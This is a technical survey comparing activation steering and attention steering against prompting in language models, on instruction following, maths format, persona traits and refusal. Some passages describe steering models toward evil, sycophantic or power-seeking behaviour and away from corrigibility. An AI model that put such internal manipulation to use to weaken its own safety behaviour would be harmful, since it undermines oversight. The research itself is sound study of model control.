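
| Method | Correct format (%) | Correct answer (%) |
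|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9 | 87.1 |
| PASTA, original strength | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, tenfold weaker | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| SpotLight, 30% target | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, 10% target | 95.4 | 78.7 |

Lowering SpotLight's target from 30% to 10% reduced its format score by about 3 points but recovered about 41 points on correct answers. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from oversteering, which a better setting could avoid. PASTA still did badly at the lower strength. Adding worked examples to the prompt beat SpotLight at both settings on both measures, without changing the model's internals.

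A language model separately judged whether answers achieved the main goal of the prompt. They did so 85.7% of the time for SpotLight with the 10% target, 84.8% for the unsteered model and 81.1% for PASTA. Venkateswaran and Contractor also found little sign of a general loss of quality when they compared answers with and without SpotLight using a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. On IFEval, the reward model scored SpotLight's answers higher 55% of the time for Llama 8B, 49% for Granite 8B and 56% for Qwen 7B. Those scores may partly reflect how well an answer follows the instruction, so they could hide a small loss of relevance.

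### Can a better vector match a prompt?

The hidden-state methods in the 15-task experiment were all simple, and stronger ones exist. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) still adds one direction at one layer, but it scored 75% to 151% higher than difference-in-means on AxBench. Prompting still outperformed it on that benchmark.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt. They measured how the prompt changes the activations at every later token, then tried to reproduce that change without the prompt.

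1. Ask a question with an added instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and record the answer.
2. Keep the answer only if a language model judges it coherent and finds the trait in it.
3. Run the model on the same question and answer, first with the instruction and then without it. The difference between the two sets of activations is the prompt's effect.
4. Train an intervention that makes the activations without the instruction as close as possible to those with it.

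The prompt's effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the steering strength vary:

h' = h + α · max(0, ⟨h, w⟩ + b) · z

The method always pushes in the same direction, z, but a trained vector w and number b determine whether it pushes and how strongly, based on the current activation. With w = (1, 0) and b = −1, the activation (3, 1) gets a push of 2αz, while (0.5, 4) gets none.

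The test covered three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and compared the methods at equal coherence, so that a vector couldn't score higher by producing garbled but trait-heavy text. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
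| Trained vector, one layer, adaptive strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, adaptive strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

With adaptive strength at every layer, hidden-state steering beat prompting in all three models. Constant vectors beat prompting in two of them, which counts against the argument that constant steering fails because it can't follow the text. Adapting the strength added 9 to 25 points when steering a single layer, but made little difference with a trained vector at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute a constant vector's effect to the tokens where it is needed.

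The training examples still came from the prompt, so these vectors store a successful instruction but don't remove the need for one. Discarding the failed answers may also explain how the vectors can outperform the prompt they were trained to copy.

Instructions about format were harder to imitate with vectors. Five of the 12 types tested contain a detail such as the number of sections, and a single vector for "several sections" can't specify whether to write two or three. Vectors applied at all layers with adaptive strength beat prompting in only one of four models on all 12 types, but in three when those five were excluded. So part of prompting's advantage is that words can specify exactly what the user wants, and attention-level methods share this advantage.

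### Using a prompt and a vector together

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested the instruction and the vector together. The table shows how often each model followed the format instructions with the trained vector applied at one layer with adaptive strength.

| Model | Prompt (%) | Vector (%) | Both (%) | Change in coherence, both against prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 62.8 | 89.8 | −2.4 |
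| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 83.2 | −4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 | −6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 66.1 | 93.1 | −0.2 |

The combination beat the prompt by 7 to 24 points but lost some coherence on a 100-point scale. An older difference-in-means method also helped when combined with the prompt, but by only 1 to 12 points. A vector that does worse than an instruction can therefore still improve results when added to it, which the 15-task experiment could not have detected.

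Results were similar for summary writing. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, each computed from 100 pairs of texts. In small models, the vectors generally controlled the summaries more strongly than prompts did. In Llama 1B, for example, prompting for optimism raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27, while a vector at strength 2 raised it to 0.79. In larger models, vectors and prompts were about equally effective.

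Strong vectors lowered summary quality, while prompts hardly affected it. At strengths above 2, the models first invented facts that suited the requested sentiment, then began repeating words. Combining the two methods reduced the vector strength needed. In Gemma 12B, a prompt with a vector at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as a vector alone at 1.5. Braun and colleagues found that this combination gave the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths.

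None of these experiments compares adding a vector with boosting attention on the same instructions, and comparing gains across papers is a poor substitute. On IFEval, Kang and Kim's tuned version of SpotLight improved on the plain prompt by about 3 points, much less than Heyman and Vandeputte's vectors did in most models. But those vectors were trained on successful examples of the instruction types in the test, whereas SpotLight needed only the instruction's location. The papers also used different models and selections of instructions.

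## Can attention-level steering adjust itself at every token?

SpotLight's results on maths problems depended heavily on its target, which someone has to find by trial and error. One target also may not suit every word of an answer. DIRECTER, which Kang and Kim introduced in March 2026, instead adjusts the steering strength at each token.

### How DIRECTER picks a token

After processing the prompt, DIRECTER ranks the layers once by how strongly steering each one disturbs the model. It then repeats these steps for every token of the answer.

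1. Run the unsteered model and note the probabilities of its two most likely tokens.
2. If the second probability is less than half the first, write the most likely token and skip the other steps.
3. Otherwise, multiply the instruction's stored keys by 100 in every layer and run the model again.
4. Take the top token of this steered run and look up its probability in the unsteered run. If that is at least half the probability of the unsteered top token, accept the steered prediction.
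5. If it is lower, drop the lower-ranked half of the layers and try again. A model with 32 layers goes down through 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. If every attempt fails, write the unsteered top token.

As a formula, a steered prediction passes if

p(steered top token) ≥ β · p(unsteered top token)

where both probabilities come from the unsteered model and β is 0.5.

Kang and Kim's project page shows a request for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, without commas. Under constant steering, the model wrote that it would obey and use no commas, but it didn't start on the itinerary. Some invented numbers for this request illustrate how the check works.

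Suppose the unsteered model gives a probability of 0.40 to a comma and 0.30 to the word "and". Since 0.30 is more than half of 0.40, DIRECTER tries steering. With all 32 layers steered, the top token is "and", which passes the threshold of 0.20, so the model writes "and".

A few words later, the unsteered model again gives the comma a probability of 0.40, with 0.25 for "and" and only 0.01 for "marks". Steering all 32 layers now makes "marks" the top token, and DIRECTER rejects it because its unsteered probability is too low. The same happens with 16 layers. With 8 layers the top token is "and", which DIRECTER accepts because 0.25 is high enough.

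The project page also has an example of a skipped token, where the top token has a probability of 90% and the next 5%. No other token reaches the required 45%, so a second run could not change the choice. With β at 0.5, DIRECTER never overrules a prediction that has a probability above two thirds, because the remaining probability is then too small for any other token to reach half of the top one.

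Skipping changes nothing if the model always picks its most likely token, as it did in all of Kang and Kim's main experiments. If the model samples tokens instead, steering could change their probabilities without changing the top token, and skipping would lose that effect.

### Multiplying a key isn't the same as adding a bias

Adding a bias is equivalent to multiplying the attention weight, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes, but multiplying a key does something else. If a token's score is s = ⟨q, k⟩ / √d, then scaling its key by α gives

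new score = ⟨q, αk⟩ / √d = αs

change in score = (α − 1)s

A bias raises every instruction token's score by the same amount, while key scaling raises positive scores in proportion to their size and lowers negative ones. The table shows one head with three instruction tokens and one token outside the instruction. The bias in the fourth column multiplies the instruction tokens' numerators by 10.

| Token | Original score | Original share | Share with bias | Share with keys × 2 | Share with keys × 100 |
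|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, first | 2 | 24% | 59% | 66% | 100% |
| Instruction, second | 1 | 9% | 22% | 9% | 0% |
| Instruction, third | −1 | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside | 3 | 66% | 16% | 24% | 0% |

The bias keeps the proportions among the instruction tokens, while key scaling exaggerates them. At a factor of 100, the best match already has practically all the attention, so a factor of 1,000 can't give it more. This fits Kang and Kim's measurements, in which accuracy on IFEval was stable for factors from 10 to 100,000 and the share of tokens that steering changed levelled off at a factor of about 100. They concluded that the factor works like an on/off switch, so DIRECTER controls the strength through the number of layers, which changed the activations much more gradually.

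Because the effect of scaling a key depends on the sign of its score, DIRECTER can suppress the instruction it is supposed to emphasise. Attention depends only on the differences between scores, so a token with a negative score can still get most of it. If an instruction token scores −1 and the only other token scores −5, the instruction gets 98% of the attention. Scaling its key by 100 lowers its score to −100, and its share drops to almost nothing. The acceptance check limits the damage to the text, but it can't make such a head emphasise the instruction.

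### Ranking the layers

To rank the layers, DIRECTER scales the instruction's keys in one layer at a time and records what happens in all of them. For layer ℓ, it computes

sensitivity(ℓ) = Σ [d(in_j, out′_j) + d(in′_j, out_j)]

The sum runs over all layers j. The vectors in_j and out_j enter and leave attention in layer j, and the primes mark their values when layer ℓ is steered. The function d is cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The first term measures changes in what a layer's attention produces, and the second measures changes that reach it from earlier layers. The full definition also subtracts the unsteered distances, but these are the same for every ℓ, so they don't affect the order.

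On general instructions, the most sensitive layers were mostly in the early and middle parts of the model, as one might expect, because steering an early layer can disturb every later one. But on maths problems with a required format, they were at both ends of the model, with many near the output.

The ranking measures how much a layer matters, not whether steering it helps, but it still proved useful. On IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.5% without steering, 81.8% with the full method, 80.2% with a random ranking, and 79.0% when DIRECTER dropped the most sensitive layers first. Most of the gain therefore remains with a random ranking.

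### How much does DIRECTER help?

Kang and Kim tested the method on IFEval, on LIFBench (instructions about long lists and documents) and on school maths problems with answers in JSON. The last column is the average of two scores from IFEval, three from LIFBench and two from the maths problems.

| Method | IFEval | LIFBench | JSON format | Maths answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 77.5 | 57.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 70.0 |
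| Worked examples in the prompt | 78.5 | 51.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| PASTA, tuned | 79.9 | 58.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 | 71.0 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 79.9 | 57.0 | 95.4 | 78.7 | 72.1 |
| DIRECTER | 81.8 | 62.0 | 99.1 | 86.9 | 76.5 |

DIRECTER is the only steering method in the table that improved the format without losing correct answers. But more than two fifths of its average gain comes from the JSON format score, and worked examples did just as well on the maths problems. DIRECTER's advantage over worked examples comes mainly from LIFBench, where the examples made the model perform worse. Kang and Kim left out LIFBench's longest texts because of memory limits, and tested 467 of its 2,766 instructions.

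The other steering methods, PASTA and SpotLight, may not have performed at their best. Kang and Kim chose PASTA's heads with only 10 or 11 examples per task to avoid giving it a large preparation advantage. According to *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), the original head search takes about two hours, so a fuller search would probably have been feasible. SpotLight's code wasn't public, so Kang and Kim rebuilt the method from its description. They also tuned both methods only on IFEval and used the same settings everywhere, which may have reduced the number of correct maths answers.

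Results on IFEval were less one-sided with other models.

| Model | Unsteered | DIRECTER | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.3 | 61.6 | 61.4 (asterisks around the instruction) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.9 | 67.1 | 67.8 (worked examples) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.4 | 74.4 | 74.9 (SpotLight) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5 | 81.8 | 79.9 (PASTA and SpotLight) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.6 | 83.5 | 81.9 (worked examples) |

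The largest gain was on Llama 3.1 8B, the model Kang and Kim used to develop and analyse the method. DIRECTER made almost no difference on the 1B model. On Qwen 7B, lowering β to 0.3 raised DIRECTER's score to 76.1, above SpotLight's, but SpotLight's target could presumably have been tuned for that model too.

In automatic grading by a language model, DIRECTER's answers accomplished the main task 91.7% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the unsteered model. Ten people rated answers to 50 of the prompts without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings put the rates at 85.9% and 84.0% and text quality as equal. The human ratings therefore showed no harm from DIRECTER, but a much smaller improvement than the automatic grading did.

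### Is the check responsible?

To isolate the effect of adjusting at each token, Kang and Kim removed the check and steered a fixed number of top-ranked layers throughout the answer. Steering one or two layers helped slightly, but accuracy fell steeply when they steered more. Every version with a fixed number did clearly worse than DIRECTER. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the check helps.

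It is weaker evidence against constant steering in general. All the fixed versions used the factor of 100, which makes a head attend to one instruction token or to none. Such an extreme push probably needs a check more than a modest bias does. A constant bias like InstABoost's would have been a fairer comparison, but the experiments didn't include one.

Another test applied the scaling to random positions in the prompt instead of the instruction. The model scored 79.2%, 1.7 points above the unsteered model, with a margin of error of 1.1 points. Kang and Kim see this as a sign that a badly marked span does little harm. It could also mean that some of DIRECTER's 4.3-point gain does not come from emphasising the right words. But IFEval prompts are short, so many of the random positions must have fallen inside the instruction.

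Another result raises the same doubt. Kang and Kim put an irrelevant instruction about refusing risky requests in front of roughly 100 IFEval prompts and steered attention towards it. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to between 71.3% and 74.0%, depending on β. The check can explain why emphasising an irrelevant instruction did no harm, but not why it helped. With so few prompts, part of the rise may be due to chance.

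Kang and Kim also tried checks that measured how far the whole steered distribution had moved from the unsteered one, instead of looking at one token. The best of these scored 74.8% on a sample of IFEval, compared with 78.2% for DIRECTER's rule and 72.6% without steering. They suspect that small changes across thousands of unlikely tokens add up and trigger rejections even when the top token is fine.

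### What the extra runs cost

In the worst case, DIRECTER runs a 32-layer model seven times for a single token, once without steering and six times with it, but the skip rule makes this uncommon. Overall, the model produced about 16% fewer tokens per second with DIRECTER than without steering, and more than twice as many as with SpotLight.

Ranking the layers increases the time to the first token from about 0.03 seconds to 1.16 seconds. The delay hardly matters in an answer of several hundred tokens, but it would make up most of the wait for a one-word reply. Memory use grew by 185 megabytes during generation, compared with 94 megabytes without steering, on top of the roughly 15 gigabytes already in use.

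### What stays fixed

DIRECTER adjusts whether and how strongly it steers at each token, but the instruction span and its other settings stay fixed for the whole answer.

The check also limits what steering can achieve, because DIRECTER can help the model follow an instruction when the model is undecided but can't correct its confident mistakes. For example, if the unsteered model gives a comma a probability of 0.80 and "and" 0.12, DIRECTER doesn't steer that token and writes the comma, even though a single comma breaks the instruction.

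On the maths problems, the unsteered model often gives competing tokens comparable probabilities. In one published example, the unsteered answer opens with "To find out", while the steered one opens with the required JSON and gives the correct result. For DIRECTER to accept that opening, the unsteered model must have given it at least half the probability of "To". Format accuracy was 99.1%, so such cases must have been common.

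*The Safety Operator* (2026) objects that SpotLight and DIRECTER can increase an instruction's influence or leave it unchanged, but offer no controlled way to reduce it below its normal level. Reducing it would help when a safety rule makes a model refuse harmless requests. Key scaling does reduce attention where scores are negative, but this is an uncontrolled side effect.

Steering also depends on which words are marked as the instruction. When Kang and Kim had Llama itself find the instruction in ordinary prompts, DIRECTER still improved accuracy from 78.3% to 80.1%. In one failure, the prompt was to write a letter in lowercase asking a friend to vote, and Llama marked "ask them to go and vote" instead of the lowercase requirement. DIRECTER then emphasised the wrong words until the end of the answer.

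A moving span is possible if the text has a suitable structure. In ATAR, a method for reasoning problems that Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, describe, the model alternates between writing a step of a plan and carrying it out. While it carries out a step, the software emphasises the original question and that step. When it plans the next step, only the question gets the emphasis. The strength also changes, according to

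strength = base strength / confidence

where confidence is the harmonic mean of the probabilities of the tokens in a step. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, this mean is 0.45, so the strength is about 2.2 times the base. One unlikely token is enough to increase it a lot.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.0% on the GSM8K maths problems with planning but no steering. Constant emphasis on the question raised this to 80.1%, and the full method raised it to 83.9%. On AQuA, another maths test, constant emphasis lowered the score from 53.2% to 48.0%, while the full method raised it to 55.5%. Span and strength change together in this comparison, so we can't tell which one mattered. These runs also adjusted the logits instead of the attention scores. ATAR improved results with PASTA as well, but the comparison between constant and moving emphasis doesn't include that version.

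### Could the same check control a steering vector?

Kang and Kim added DIRECTER's check to PASTA and SpotLight. After each rejection, PASTA's steering became ten times weaker, and SpotLight's target, which started at 30%, dropped by 10 percentage points. Both methods improved substantially on IFEval, though their starting settings had badly oversteered.

One prompt told the model to repeat a sentence before writing a blog post. With ordinary PASTA, the model output the instruction itself, "First repeat the sentence above word for word without change". With the check, it repeated the right sentence and wrote the post.

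One could reduce a steering vector's coefficient after each rejection in the same way. This might work well for tone or style, where several words are often plausible, but it would work badly for the many steering vectors meant to produce text that is unlikely without steering. For example, if the unsteered model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 as the first word and "Sorry" 0.01, the check would stop a refusal vector from changing that word.

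Other ways of controlling a fixed vector at each token have had some success. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) steered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to say when a maths problem has no solution. Without per-token control, strong steering also made the model give up on 60% to 80% of the solvable problems it had been getting right, up from about 1% without steering. Steering only at tokens where a probe's output exceeded 0.5 greatly reduced this damage and kept much of the benefit. The probe uses the hidden state, so this method doesn't require the desired word to be plausible already.

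*Steer Where It Matters* (2026) compared constant and varying steering strength along the same direction in models that describe images. Constant steering disturbed many words unrelated to the image. A schedule that steered more strongly at words naming objects disturbed the other words less. This result shows what good timing could achieve, but the schedule relied on annotations to identify the object words, so it doesn't show that a detector could provide that timing.

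An earlier hidden-state method, Dynamic Activation Composition, also compares steered and unsteered predictions, and uses the comparison to set the strength of a fixed vector at each step. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested ACT, Dynamic Activation Composition and several fading schedules on OLMo 3 7B against two much simpler schedules, which add the vector only at the last prompt token or only at that token and the next four.

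Across five tasks, including refusal, politeness and the format of a final maths answer, the adaptive methods sometimes controlled the behaviour more strongly than the brief push, but they didn't consistently do better on control and general ability together. The brief push even affected the format of answers that came after long reasoning. For traits like these, checking every token may be unnecessary because the opening words, and the altered activations stored with them, continue to influence the later text. Zhu and Zhu point out that tasks requiring control at several stages still need testing.

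### Steering only when a head drifts

*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a different check. Its method, MAGS, monitors a few attention heads for signs that the model's reasoning is going wrong. Despite the name, MAGS changes the heads' outputs rather than their attention weights, so it is a form of hidden-state steering.

Li and colleagues do most of the work offline. The model writes up to eight solutions to each training problem, and they keep only the problems with both correct and wrong solutions. For each problem and each head, they subtract the average output in the correct solutions from the average in the wrong ones. They then find the few directions for each head that best capture these differences across problems, and call them the error subspace. They also compute the head's average output over all correct solutions, μ, and set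 a threshold τ that its outputs in correct solutions rarely exceed. Finally, they select the one or three heads that best separate correct solutions from wrong ones on other problems.

During generation, let a be a head's output and P the projection onto its error subspace. At each token, MAGS intervenes if

‖P(a − μ)‖² > τ

and replaces the output with

a′ = a − αP(a − μ)

Suppose μ = (1, 1), the error subspace is the vertical direction, τ = 4 and α = 1. The output (3, 2) is 1 unit off vertically, and 1² is below 4, so MAGS leaves it unchanged. The outputs (3, 5) and (3, −4) are 4 and 5 units off, so MAGS moves the first down and the second up to (3, 1). Like SADI, MAGS follows a rule fixed in advance, under which the size and direction of the push depend on the current activations.

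The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Best fixed" is the better of two methods that apply a constant change, one by shifting head outputs and the other by rotating the activations. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B: unsteered | Best fixed | MAGS | Gemma 4 E4B: unsteered | Best fixed | MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.8 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
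| GSM8K | 86.0 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 59.1 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 51.8 | 60.4 |
| MBPP | 56.2 | 54.8 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 | 60.4 |

MAGS scored higher than the unsteered model in all eight comparisons, while the fixed methods sometimes scored lower than it, especially in programming with Gemma. MAGS's lead over the best fixed method is often small, and on GSM8K with Gemma they tied. The gain of 4.3 points on HumanEval with Llama is seven problems out of 164. The 95% confidence intervals for MAGS and the unsteered model overlap on every benchmark, although a test comparing the methods problem by problem would be more sensitive.

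In a separate test, GPT-OSS 20B wrote chemical formulas as text. The fixed shift produced a higher share of valid molecules than MAGS (57.8% against 54.8%), but MAGS's molecules had better predicted binding to a target protein.

The best MATH-500 result also depends on the value of α. With α = 1, Llama scored 53.0%, but with values from 0.3 to 0.7 it scored 49.2% to 50.2%, slightly below the best rotation. All three methods' scores in the main comparison match those of the best settings found in a search on MATH-500 itself, so they are probably a little too high. MAGS was much less sensitive to bad settings, though. It never fell below the unsteered model, while the fixed methods fell to about 21% at their worst.

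Li and colleagues argue that heads drift at the moment an error occurs, but their validation doesn't show this. They labelled each solution by its final answer and tested whether a head's largest deviation could be used to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. They highlighted heads that scored above 0.65, a modest signal given that 0.5 is chance. Locating the error would require labels for individual steps.

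The threshold also makes some false alarms unavoidable. If it is set at the 95th percentile of tokens from correct solutions, a head will trigger at about one in 20 tokens when the reasoning is sound. Li and colleagues credit the trigger with protecting correct steps, but the fixed methods they compare it with also use different directions and heads. Applying the MAGS correction at every token, with the same heads and subspace, would show how much the trigger contributes.

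## What happens when a fixed vector is placed inside attention?

MAGS differed from the fixed methods it was compared with both in where it acted and in whether it adapted. Many comparisons have this problem, which makes it hard to tell which difference caused the results. One way to separate the two is to add a constant vector in different places, such as the residual stream, the outputs of attention heads, or the queries and values inside them. If the results change a lot with location, some of the failures that critics blame on fixed vectors must have other causes.

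### Two routes through a head

An attention head uses queries and keys to select which tokens to read, and values to copy information from them. A fixed vector can act on either process. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) works out the effect of adding the same vector r at every token to the queries, the keys or the values.

The values are the simplest case. If the head gives token j an attention weight of w_j, its output becomes

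Σ w_j (v_j + r) = Σ w_j v_j + r

because the weights add up to 1. The output shifts by r at every step, whatever the text contains.

Adding r to every key has no effect at all. It raises every score by ⟨q, r⟩ / √d, which is the same amount for every token, and the softmax ignores such a shift. (This requires adding r after the model has encoded each token's position in its key.)

Adding r to the queries changes each token's score by an amount that depends on that token's key. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which the constant vector's effect on the head varies with the text.

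These results change if only the answer's tokens receive the vector, as in many steering experiments. The output then shifts by r times the share of attention that goes to answer tokens. If that share is 10% early in the answer and 60% later, the shift grows from 0.1r to 0.6r. Its direction is still fixed, but its strength depends on the text. The vector's effect on the keys no longer cancels out either, because answer tokens gain or lose attention relative to prompt tokens.

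### Which route does a residual-stream vector take?

A vector in the residual stream enters the queries, keys and values of every later layer, so algebra alone can't show which of these matters. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested this for vectors that control refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. At each step of an answer, they ran the model on the text so far without the vector and stored its attention weights. They then ran it again with the vector, but replaced the new attention weights in every layer with the stored ones. This prevented the vector from changing which tokens the heads copied from, while still letting it change what they copied.

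Freezing the attention weights in this way reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average. The table compares this with the results of blocking other parts of the model.

| What they blocked | Average loss of steering effect (%) |
|---|---|
| Changes to attention weights | 8.8 |
| All changes to values | 64.0 |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to values | 47.0 |
| Only the vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.2 |

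The losses add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap. For instance, a change in one layer's values also reaches the MLPs above it. In all three models, freezing the attention weights caused a much smaller loss (3% to 15%, depending on the model and the test set) than freezing the values (47% to 96%).

Cheng and colleagues also derived what the vector s directly adds to the output of each later head:

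contribution of head h = c · (s ⊙ γ) W_h

Here γ contains the fixed weights of the normalisation step, and W_h combines the matrix that produces the head's values with the one that maps its output back into the residual stream. Only c, a positive number, depends on the text, so each head adds a vector in its own constant direction, and the text changes only that vector's length. This is close to what Kang and Kim mean by calling steering vectors static.

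In the Gemma and Llama models, vectors made by different methods worked through largely the same connections. Difference-in-means vectors and two kinds of trained vector had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 when applied at the same layer, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The connections identified for one vector also carried most of the effect of another.

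The study covers one concept and one layer per model. A model can refuse a request without retrieving any particular detail from it, so attention weights may matter more for a trait such as quoting the user's own words. The frozen weights came from a model that was processing the steered text, so they still changed with that text as it grew. The experiment therefore rules out a large role only for the vector's direct influence on the weights.

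### Three heads instead of the whole stream

If a steering vector works mainly through what the heads copy, one can add it directly to the outputs of the relevant heads. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) did this early on in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best was right 83.3% of the time. The researchers then added a fixed vector to the outputs of the 48 heads with the best probes.

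Steering raised the benchmark's main score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. In LLaMA itself, Li and colleagues raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3% by steering selected heads, but only to 35.4% by steering every head at the strength that worked best for that method. Stronger steering also made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but uninformative.

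To find attention heads that produce a persona, Izawa and colleagues followed difference-in-means vectors for six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and defeatist) through the layers of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed almost constant.

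Within that layer, Izawa and colleagues scored each head by the dot product between its contribution and the persona vector of the layer's whole attention output. The same three heads scored highest for all six personas. To check that these heads do more than correlate with a persona, they prompted Qwen to adopt one and set the outputs of its high-scoring heads to zero. The trait score dropped sharply, while zeroing random heads caused no such drop. They named the high-scoring heads Style Modulation Heads.

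They then compared five places to put a difference-in-means vector. At each place, they varied the strength and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They summarized each method by the average trait control it can achieve while keeping coherence at or above 80. For each persona, they tried adding the trait under a neutral prompt and removing it under a prompt that asked for it, which gives 12 conditions per model.

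Steering the three heads gave the best trade-off in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The table shows three of the conditions. Higher is better in every column.

| Where the vector acts | Qwen, adding humour | Llama, removing humour | Llama, adding hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.7 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 94.0 | 56.3 |
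| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 89.1 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 100.0 | 38.5 |
| Three heads plus heads that push the opposite way | 41.1 | 88.7 | 25.9 |

The exceptions in Llama came from strengthening the three safety-related traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). For these traits, steering the residual stream after attention worked best, and steering the three heads came second. Steering the residual stream also sometimes lowered scores for knowledge and instruction following less than steering the heads did. From those scores, Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful answers involve more than style and depend partly on the circuits for facts and instructions.

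The pattern was also less tidy in larger models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B had similar heads, but in several layers instead of one, and in Gemma the persona direction turned sharply more than once. Size may be the reason, but these models also have different architectures.

### Is it the place or the vector?

Izawa and colleagues blame the loss of coherence on the residual stream, which mixes information from all earlier layers. In their view, steering there amplifies noise that has nothing to do with the persona. But steering head outputs is itself a way of adding a constant vector to the residual stream. As Li and colleagues pointed out, it makes no difference how many heads one steers in a layer, because the combined effect is a single constant vector:

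change to the residual stream = α Σ r_h O_h

The sum is over the steered heads, r_h is the vector added to head h, and O_h is the matrix that maps the head's output back into the stream. Li and colleagues stored this sum in the model's bias terms, constants that a layer adds anyway, so the steering took no extra computation.

Adding the same sum to the residual stream just after attention would therefore give exactly the same result. At any one layer, "residual stream after attention" and "three heads" both add a constant vector and differ only in which vector they add. The three heads do better because their vector is better.

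Steering with only the part of a vector that comes from certain heads can avoid unwanted changes. As a toy example, suppose the difference-in-means vector in the residual stream is (3, 4). The three heads contribute (3, 0), which carries the humour. The rest of the model contributes (0, 4), which reflects some other difference between the two sets of answers, such as their length. Adding the full vector causes 4 units of unwanted change for every 3 units of humour, while adding only the three heads' contribution causes no unwanted change.

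Adding the same vector to every token's values also shifts the head's output by a constant. Steering values and steering head outputs therefore differ only in how the vector is chosen. A fixed vector has a different kind of effect only when it is added to the queries.

### A fixed query vector with a changing effect

In Luo and colleagues' formula, a query vector shifts attention towards tokens whose keys align with it, so its effect can change whenever the model writes a new token. Suppose the query vector r is (1, 0), the steering strength is 1, and the head would attend equally to every token without steering. (The example omits the division by √d.) The text has two tokens, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 0). The vector raises the first token's share of attention from 50% to 73%. The model then writes a third token, with the key (3, 0). Without steering, each token would now get 33%. With the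 same vector, the new token gets 84% and the first token's share falls to 11%.

So a fixed query vector can follow a text in a limited sense. It draws attention to whichever tokens have matching keys, including tokens the model generates along the way, but it always matches the same kind of key. Users don't have to mark those tokens, whereas with SpotLight or InstABoost they must mark an instruction. MetaSteer's learned matrices are more flexible because the change they make to a query depends on the current token.

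A query vector can also bring in only information already in the context. Torop and colleagues' experiments fit this limit well. They computed difference-in-means vectors at several sites and tuned the strength of each. For the behaviours, they allowed at most 3% of the validation answers to become ungrammatical or incoherent. Each cell lists the result for Llama 3.1 8B first and Gemma 2 9B second.

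| Site of the vector | Power-seeking (1–4) | Corrigibility (1–4) | TruthfulQA, open answers (%) | TruthfulQA, two choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 / 1.62 | 1.94 / 1.56 | 46.1 / 67.5 | 72.0 / 83.5 |
| Residual stream | 2.49 / 2.57 | 2.78 / 2.45 | 77.0 / 79.4 | 81.5 / 84.0 |
| Head outputs | 2.62 / 2.27 | 2.59 / 1.87 | 67.1 / 67.5 | 78.6 / 84.0 |
| Values | 2.98 / 2.57 | 2.93 / 3.17 | 83.1 / 82.7 | 79.0 / 86.0 |
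| Queries | 2.54 / 1.73 | 3.29 / 2.66 | 65.8 / 75.7 | 84.4 / 86.8 |
| Queries and values | 3.11 / 2.70 | 3.49 / 3.61 | 80.7 / 86.4 | 84.4 / 87.7 |

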